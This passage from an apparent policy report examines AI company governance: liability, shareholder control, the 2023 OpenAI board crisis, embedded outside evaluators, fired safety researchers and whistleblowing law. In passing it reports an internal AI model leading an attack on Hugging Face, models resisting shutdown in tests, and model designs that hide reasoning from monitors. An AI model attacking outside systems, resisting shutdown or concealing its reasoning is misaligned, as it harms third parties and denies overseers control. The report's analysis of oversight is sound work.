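The harms in the bottom rows are why many people worry about advanced AI, and for these harms damages can't replace rules that apply before an accident. But liability for smaller harms can also help here, because both kinds of harm can have the same early signs. The message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026 was an early sign of the breach in July, and it might equally have been an early sign of something much worse. If the prospect of paying damages to a company like Hugging Face persuades a developer to follow up such signs, the same monitors and on-call staff will also watch for larger dangers. However, liability gives the developer no reason to pay for extra protection that is needed only against a catastrophe.

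## How shareholders and investors press on safety decisions

When an AI company pays damages, its shareholders lose money, so they have a reason to want it to be careful. But they also gain when it releases a profitable model before a rival does. Whether they make the company safer depends on what else they own and how much power they have over its leaders.

### How owners influence a company

Owners and investors can press on a company in several ways.

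- Votes: shareholders normally elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive.
- Board seats: a large investor may negotiate the right to name a director, who sees confidential information and votes on major decisions.
- New funding: investors can refuse to put in more money, or attach conditions to it.
- Share price: a falling price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the wealth of executives.
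- Staff equity: employees who own shares gain and lose with the investors, and they can threaten to leave.
- Lawsuits: shareholders can sue directors who neglect their duties, or a company that misled them.

The leading AI companies have mostly taken control of the board away from outside investors. They still need investors' money and their own employees.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities to serve that purpose, even if this lowers its share price.

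Outsiders can hardly enforce that duty. The public purpose lets directors put safety first, but Delaware law, which governs the company, protects any informed and disinterested choice they make unless no sensible person would have made it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance the directors strike, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A person harmed by a model can sue for damages but can't challenge that balance.

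Who chooses the directors therefore matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that the Trust's appointees became a majority only in April 2026.

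The other main source of power is a single special share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own together. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that this share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders decide by majority how to vote it. If they can't agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, the founders keep control even if they give away 98% of their ordinary shares.

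Suppose Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wanted to release a model that his safety staff thought was dangerous. The Trust could not order a delay, because the prospectus gives it no say in daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). But the four directors it elected could outvote the other three and dismiss him. If they refused to act, the Trust could replace them.

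This protection works only if the trustees hear about the danger and understand it. The chair runs a global health organisation, and the others are a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty in late October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi judges that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trustees and committee members are accomplished, but they would depend on Anthropic's staff or outside reviewers to explain test results.

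The Trust can also be overruled. Lawyers who helped design it, and who called it "a kind of modest experiment", wrote in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could do this, and that the required majority would grow over time. thezvi reads the 2026 prospectus as giving the power to the founders and employees together. If that is right, the people the Trust is supposed to restrain could get rid of it, while Amazon and Google could no longer hope to assemble the votes to do so.

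### OpenAI, Google and Meta

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the public benefit corporation that runs OpenAI's business. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Later funding has probably diluted these stakes. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them, so Microsoft's slightly larger stake did not give Microsoft control of the board.

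The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the charitable assets of OpenAI's non-profit, set conditions before allowing the company's restructuring. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation and can stop a release. These conditions are stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law, and state officials have a direct interest in enforcing them.

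The weak point is that the Foundation's directors largely oversee themselves, since all but one also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring. The conditions also may not survive a share offering. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement because the structure made it hard to list at a good price.

Google and Meta have no equivalent of the Trust or the Foundation. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes at its parent, Alphabet, through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta with roughly 13% of the shares.

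| Company | Who chooses most of the directors | Formal power of outside investors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Less than half of the general vote |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Rights to returns, but no control of the board |
| Google | Page and Brin | Just under half of the votes |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | About 40% of the votes |

So at all four companies, outside investors can't force the leaders to speed up or slow down by voting them out. Whether a founder's control helps safety therefore depends on the founder's judgement. Zuckerberg's votes, for example, protected Meta from people who wanted it to be more careful. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of pushing back against shareholders who raised the subject at its annual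 meetings.

### The OpenAI board crisis of 2023

OpenAI's earlier structure gave its board more freedom from investors than almost any other company's board had. The non-profit's directors controlled the business and owed its shareholders no duty to increase profits. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples.

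Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision shortly before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion and might have collapsed without Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff with valuable equity. Altman had his job back five days after the dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

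The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision. They lost because OpenAI without its staff and Microsoft's computers would have been worth little to anyone, including a board that wanted to use it for the public good.

The episode's implications for safety are less clear. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI's new board concluded that the old board had removed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts can be true, because a board that can't trust what its chief executive tells it can't oversee safety, even if no particular product has alarmed it.

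The directors also weakened their own position by telling employees almost nothing for days, beyond the fact that they had dismissed a popular leader. Some employees probably signed the letter out of loyalty or because their colleagues had, and these motives cannot be separated from the financial one. The board might have kept some of the staff on its side if it had published its evidence on the first day.

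Anthropic's clients and investors asked that weekend whether the same thing could happen there. TIME reports that the company's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. That was a sensible answer for worried customers, but it is a little troubling for safety. If investors can be confident that a board will never remove a chief executive against their wishes, the public can't expect much from the board's power to remove one.

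The coalition that defeated OpenAI's board consisted of a chief executive, employees with shares and a large investor. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's chief executive and employees with shares now have a formal power to overrule its Trust. Anthropic counts the employees' special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, which is a partial safeguard. The employees with the most votes will therefore have given up a lot of money, though they may still be loyal to their leaders.

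### Amoral drift

In "Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value" (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how a company can lose its principles even when most of its owners don't want it to. They called this amoral drift.

Suppose shares in Corvid, the imaginary company, are worth $100 while it tests its models carefully, and would be worth $120 if it cut the testing. A bidder offers $110 a share. Most of Corvid's thousands of shareholders would rather it stayed careful. But each owns so little that keeping their own shares won't stop the takeover, so each may as well take the extra $10. The bidder gets control, cuts the testing and makes $10 a share. If the shareholders had voted on whether to cut the testing, they might have rejected the idea.

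A takeover bidder who bought every ordinary share in Anthropic or OpenAI still wouldn't control the board. "Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance," an unsigned Harvard Law Review note from 2025, argues that drift toward profit can continue without a takeover, because AI companies depend on a few suppliers of money and computing power and on a small number of researchers. These suppliers and researchers can press for profit by threatening to withhold what the company needs, as they did at OpenAI in 2023.

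Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, is also sceptical of structures like the Trust. After the OpenAI crisis he argued that taking away directors' financial stake removes one temptation but gives them no reason to protect the public. Research he published in 2021 with Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel suggests that allowing directors to protect other groups does not mean they will. They examined more than 100 sales of American companies to private equity firms, under state laws that let directors consider employees and communities as well as shareholders. The directors negotiated large gains for shareholders, and often for executives, but very little protection for anyone else.

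That is strong evidence against relying on public benefit status by itself. It applies less directly to the Trust, because shareholders elected the directors in those sales, while trustees who hold no shares elect most of Anthropic's directors. When Tallarita discussed the offering on *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, he was still working out what would make such a commitment last.

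Another reply to the drift argument is that employees don't always push for profit, as the petition at OpenAI to slow frontier development showed. Whether their bargaining power speeds a company up or slows it down depends on their beliefs and any equity they own.

Gradual pressure from spending commitments now seems the more serious danger to caution. By the time it listed, Anthropic had promised about $895 billion for purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Even before its share sale, the company had enough cash to cover the first year's payments nearly twice over, so investors can't force it to release a model next month by withholding money. But it will need much more revenue or funding to pay for the rest. Some of its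 contracts require payment whether or not it uses the computers, as thezvi notes, so a long pause would leave it paying for computers that brought in less revenue.

Some of the suppliers are also investors and competitors. Google has invested in Anthropic, rents it computers and builds rival models. Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Their shares carry no general vote, and neither do the shares that Nvidia, Microsoft and five other technology companies bought for $26 billion alongside the listing, according to the German report *Anthropic-IPO*. Their leverage comes from what they supply, as it did in 2023.

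### When investors should want more caution

Shareholders can also lose from a reckless release, since a model that breaks into customers' systems hurts sales as well as the customers. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that investors should ask how "model misbehavior" affects whether the AI companies can keep growing.

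Many investors have a further reason for caution, because they own shares in the companies that a model might harm. Suppose a release would earn an AI company $10 billion and cost other businesses an expected $15 billion, for example through cyberattacks, and the AI company would never have to pay those costs. Someone who owns 1% of the AI company and no other shares would gain $100 million. Someone who owns 1% of every business would also gain $100 million but lose an expected $150 million on their other shares, for an expected net loss of $50 million.

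This is a special case of Hart and Zingales's theory, in which shareholders care about more than one company's market value. They may own other companies, breathe the air a factory pollutes, or object to causing harm. Hart and Zingales would let shareholders vote on choices that affect these concerns, particularly when a company can't separate its profit from the damage and shareholders can't undo the damage later with their own money.

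Pension funds and index funds own shares in nearly every large listed company, but much of the harm from an AI system would fall on households, governments and private businesses, whose losses don't appear in the funds' accounts. Suppose listed companies bear only 40% of the $15 billion, or $6 billion.

| Investor | Gain from the AI company | Loss on other holdings | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
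| 1% of the AI company alone | $100 million | None | Gains $100 million |
| 1% of every business | $100 million | $150 million | Loses $50 million |
| 1% of every listed company | $100 million | $60 million | Gains $40 million |

An index fund concerned only with returns would now favour the release, even though the release still does more harm than good. In this example, the fund would oppose it only if listed companies bore more than two-thirds of the harm.

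Tallarita made a related case against relying on index funds in "The Limits of Portfolio Primacy" (2023), which dealt with climate change. Fund managers run many funds, and a policy that helps one can hurt another, such as a fund that holds only technology shares. They can press listed companies but not private ones. Their small fees also give them little reason to spend heavily on campaigns against powerful executives.

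Index funds have hardly any votes at Anthropic. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that they might buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, which would be about 294 million shares, or roughly 2% of the company. The founders would outvote the funds even if the funds owned every share on the market.

Investors are even less able to deter a catastrophe. Like a judgment-proof company, those who own only the AI company have nothing more to lose once it is bankrupt. Diversified investors would lose much more, so they have more reason to favor caution. But market prices can't reflect the risk of human extinction well. Nobody would be around to collect on a bet that it would happen, and thezvi notes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

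### What directors have to know

Shareholders can sue directors who fail to watch for serious dangers. The rule comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case. Directors are liable if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting such dangers to them, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its reports. Shareholders usually sue on the company's behalf, so any money recovered goes to the company.

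Judges used to dismiss nearly all shareholder claims that directors had failed to oversee their company. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no procedure that required managers to pass the reports on. The court thought that a company that sells only food must at least try to keep its board informed about whether the food is safe.

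A judge applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after the two 737 MAX crashes. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and didn't regularly discuss safety. The directors settled that year for $237.5 million without admitting fault, and their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to recruit a director with safety experience and appoint an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns.

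This duty addresses coordination failures almost exactly. If shareholders sued OpenAI's directors over the attack on Hugging Face, their lawyers would ask how the team that saw the agents' message board in May could have reported it to the Safety and Security Committee. Shareholders could request board minutes even before suing. But OpenAI has a committee, written procedures and a way for staff to report concerns, and Delaware courts require only an honest attempt at oversight. Even a system that was badly designed or failed under pressure would probably protect the directors.

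The duty does even less to address conflicts of interest. If directors discuss a warning and then approve a legal but risky release, courts will usually treat the approval as a business decision and not intervene. Directors should worry mainly about having no evidence that they discussed the warning.

### Warning investors about extinction

Anthropic filed its public prospectus on October 26, 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks take up nearly a third of the 335-page document. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, they run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Facebook, now Meta, went public.

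In the best-known sentence of its prospectus, Anthropic says that people inside and outside the company are concerned about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from sufficiently advanced AI without appropriate safeguards, as quoted in Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions the subject only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

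American securities law requires a company to tell investors about the main risks of buying its shares. If the prospectus contains an important falsehood or omits something investors needed to know, buyers can sue, generally without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Anthropic's warning that it may put safety ahead of profit makes it much harder for them to claim later that the company hid this risk. It also gives executives some legal protection if they do put safety first, since investors knew they might.

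The warning does not protect Anthropic against anyone else. A third party harmed by one of its models never agreed to the risk, and could quote the warning as evidence that the company knew about it. The warning also does not oblige Anthropic to reduce the danger it describes.

A company can also be sued for warning investors that something might happen when it already has. Facebook told investors that outsiders could misuse its users' data, although it knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. A federal appeals court let the investors' lawsuit continue in 2023, and in 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal without deciding the question. Anthropic seems to have avoided this mistake on at least one point, because its prospectus states that its models have resisted shutdown in tests.

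This gives a listed company a new reason to coordinate, because the lawyers who write its reports may publish something misleading if they don't know what its models did last month. Listed companies must also announce a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is important. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share offerings, wrote that rule for attacks on a company's own systems, so the rule may not cover an attack by the company's model on someone else's systems.

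National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains that SEC staff can ask a company for a fuller account of its risks before a listing. The staff review what the company tells investors, not whether its product is safe to build. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic's September draft gave no figure for safety spending. Anthropic had separately disclosed that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July. Shareholders would learn more if the company reported that figure every quarter than if it added another 90 pages of warnings.

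Shareholders can ask for such figures by putting a proposal to the annual meeting. In 2024, proposals for reports on the use of AI won about 37% of the votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix. Proposals about AI and misinformation at Alphabet and Meta won less than a fifth, but those totals include the founders' votes and so understate support among other shareholders. If a founder with 60% of the votes opposes a proposal and it gets 20%, half of the other votes went in favour.

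Votes on shareholder proposals are usually advisory, and companies can now avoid them more easily. In November 2025 the SEC announced that its staff would stop ruling on most company requests to exclude proposals during the coming season. At Anthropic, the founders could use their 50.1% of the vote to defeat any proposal they disliked. Still, a large protest vote embarrasses executives, and safety staff can see from it that some owners agree with them.

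### Whether listing makes a company safer

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company sold them at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and they closed the day at $97.17. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that Anthropic's duty to the public might lead some investors to pay less for the stock. If any did, demand from other investors outweighed the effect. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from the offering, in addition to the $26 billion from technology companies.

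OpenAI also filed confidentially for a listing in June, but Altman signalled in September that the company wouldn't go ahead while safety risks were mounting. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI is expected to list as early as 2027.

Anthropic's stock market listing should make its claims easier to verify. The company now has to publish audited accounts and report regularly on its risks, and it can be sued if it misleads investors. At the opening bell, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe. Courts often dismiss suits over such general promises. But it would be much riskier for Anthropic to make a false claim that is specific and dated, such as that it waited 14 days before using a new model for research.

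The effect on willingness to delay is probably worse. Thousands of employees can now check their phones to see what each delay does to the share price. Amodei owns about 245 million shares, so a fall of $1 costs him roughly $245 million on paper. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce his own share of that loss to about $49 million. The pledge helps, but someone who plans to give billions to good causes may want the share price to rise as much as someone who plans to keep the money.

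Research on workplace safety gives some reason to worry about shareholder pressure. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017) found that injury rates at American companies were about 5 to 15% higher in years when profits met or just beat analysts' forecasts. Managers straining to meet the forecasts seem to have pushed workers harder or spent less on safety. Jonathan Cohn and colleagues (2021) found that injuries fell after private equity firms bought and delisted public companies. AI laboratories are very different from warehouses and factories, and Anthropic's founders are harder to remove than most managers, but they too now face analysts' forecasts.

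Staff may become more independent once they can sell their shares. Most existing holders must keep the bulk of their shares for up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, although employees could sell up to 10% from the first day. In 2023, OpenAI's staff were waiting for a share sale that depended on their chief executive. An engineer who has already sold enough to live on has less to lose by objecting or resigning. But the company could also lose its most experienced safety researchers this way. Shai Bernstein (2015) compared companies that listed with others that filed to list and then withdrew, and found that listing led skilled inventors to leave.

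Anthropic's announcement of a training delay, less than two weeks after it listed, was an early test of the pessimistic view. Its stock rose, so the company didn't have to choose between safety and its investors. A delay that made the stock fall sharply would be more informative, especially if Anthropic kept to it. So would several years of data on the proportion of its computing that it uses for safety. OpenAI offers a rough comparison while it stays private. If that proportion fell at Anthropic after May 2027 but held steady at OpenAI, or if Anthropic's releases began to cluster just before quarters ended, the listing would be a likely cause.

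## Outside evaluators, audits and industry bodies

Courts usually examine a danger only after it has hurt somebody, and shareholders depend on what a company puts in its reports. An outside reviewer can examine a model while it is still in training. The review's value depends on who chooses the reviewer, who pays, what the reviewer may see and publish, and whether anyone has to act on the findings.

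### Promises of employee-like access

Until recently, companies mostly gave outside testers a model and little else. METR, one of the non-profits that reviewed the Hugging Face breach, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026. METR (2026) disclosed that its post about the results needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

On September 12, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

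Anthropic's first appointment was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic is itself paying for Faculty's work, although it thinks the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. When Anthropic announced the appointment, it had not settled what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report.

In October, Reuters reported that as late as October 5 both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Its anonymous sources said the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

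Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that new firms would need its approval to publish until they had built a working relationship. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

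Companies reasonably worry about revealing secrets, since a new model design could be worth billions to a rival. But evaluators may need the same information to judge whether the model is dangerous, and a company that decides what counts as secret can remove the evidence for an unwelcome finding.

Evaluators may also soften a report without being told to. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face review but needed six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. They stood by their conclusions, but said they had not wanted to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. No contract about editorial control can remove that pressure, because the company can still decide not to invite them back.

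### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and METR had agreed on terms by October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. The first eight weeks of the arrangement end around mid-December.

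Few evaluators get terms as good as METR's. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, with METR on the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, on the lowest. Evaluators on the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates.

OpenAI announced its programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The first three mainly test whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice. METR, for example, will check OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests missed.

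| Evaluator | Who pays | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR takes no payment | Most of what Anthropic's risk staff see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its own conclusions, with narrow redactions |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR | Reports that Anthropic approves |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Its own report after redactions, with no results on internal-only models |

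Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot from early December and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will report what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was internal, so Transluce could not publish a finding of similar behaviour in such a model.

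Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

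Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors (NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. His conclusion seems right, and Transluce's description supports it.

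The restriction on Slack matters because OpenAI's staff do most of their coordination there. An assessor who can't read it would struggle to find out who knew about the agents' message board in May, and none of the four assessors has been asked to. They are assessing models, tests and monitors, so nobody in the programme is checking whether warnings reach the people who can act on them. By contrast, METR's agreement with Anthropic covers the company's practices and incidents.

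### Who picks and pays the reviewer

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) instead assigned some plants a randomly chosen auditor, paid from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each mattered. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the risk from an AI model.

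Who chooses the evaluator can matter even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose any one evaluator has a 30% chance of missing the danger in a new model from Corvid, the imaginary company. If a regulator assigns the evaluator, the model has a 30% chance of passing. If Corvid can try three evaluators and publish only the most favourable report, the chance rises to about 66% (1 − 0.7³), assuming the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated.

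METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Over six months in 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million, mostly enough to operate without the companies' money, but it still needs their permission for access. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could help with funding, access and independence.

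None of these agreements is known to require a company to act on an evaluator's findings. One useful feature of OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce is that the unredacted report goes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. A warning from Transluce would therefore reach somebody with power over the chief executive without passing through his staff.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

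Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three of the employees who had worked most with outsiders.

All three had worked on a 2025 paper about monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what followed. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs for models that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal asking companies not to adopt them. Balesni helped write a similar proposal inside OpenAI and discussed it with a board member. He says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he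 removed company secrets before sharing it.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access.

On September 1, The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the leaker. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later the company called all three into separate meetings at 2pm and dismissed them.

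The three safety researchers OpenAI fired each reported a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company thought he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said it accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

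OpenAI first accused the three researchers of mishandling confidential information and of a pattern of misconduct, according to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*. After the three published a letter to OpenAI's leaders, the company said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the statement at length. OpenAI later told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself.

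All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Wiblin suspects the stated reasons were pretexts, because they were weak and because they differed even though the meetings were held at the same time. But three people may well have broken different rules, and a company can't easily describe leaked information without disclosing it again. The leak inquiry gives OpenAI an ordinary motive for acting when it did, but it doesn't show that any of the three was responsible, and OpenAI has published no evidence that they were.

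In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said his alleged leak was a safety document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment.

Whatever OpenAI's motive was, its staff have learned that talking to evaluators is risky. Talking to METR was part of Korbak's job. If he could lose that job over how he did it, without a written explanation, a colleague with no such role has little idea what is allowed. The rules for the November programme may add to the worry. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation gets far, so an employee who is afraid of the company will probably not contact Apollo at all.

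Anthropic has a better rule. It told employees to share information with METR unless the information falls into a listed category, so they can check the list before they speak. The list includes model architecture, however, which is the subject that worried the three researchers at OpenAI. METR may be able to test whether a model's reasoning is still readable, but it won't see a design that threatens to make that reasoning unreadable.

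### Whistleblowing channels and the law

An employee who can't safely talk to an evaluator may still be able to report a danger to the company or the government. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a row over non-disclosure agreements that seemed to require staff to get permission before approaching regulators. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that reports under the policy go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also defend the company against them. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, wants companies to publish how many reports they get and what they do about them. OpenAI had not agreed to publish this information when Transformer reported on it in late 2025.

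California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans retaliation against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and update their directors on the reports every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

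The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act, so it doesn't cover telling METR or a journalist. A general worry that future models will be harder to monitor might not qualify as the specific danger required. The protection also excludes contractors, although an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have included them.

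Anthropic's employees gained some protection when the company listed its shares in November, because federal law protects staff of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. The law would cover an employee who reported that the company had misled investors about a model, but not one who reported a danger the company had honestly disclosed.

California could close the largest gap by adding approved evaluators to the list of people employees may tell. The evaluators would need a duty to keep trade secrets confidential, as government officials already have.

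### Audits under state and European law

California has begun to give outside reviewers official status. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bills, OpenAI on the day Newsom signed them.

Under SB 813 as it stood in April, a state commission would set standards and license verifiers, and an AI company that passed their checks would get some protection from liability. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that companies could choose whether to take part. The bill thus relied on a reward instead of a penalty, and the reward is worth most to a company that expects to be sued and can easily pass. A company that expects to fail has little reason to take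 part. The register makes auditors easier to trace but doesn't by itself make anyone hire them.

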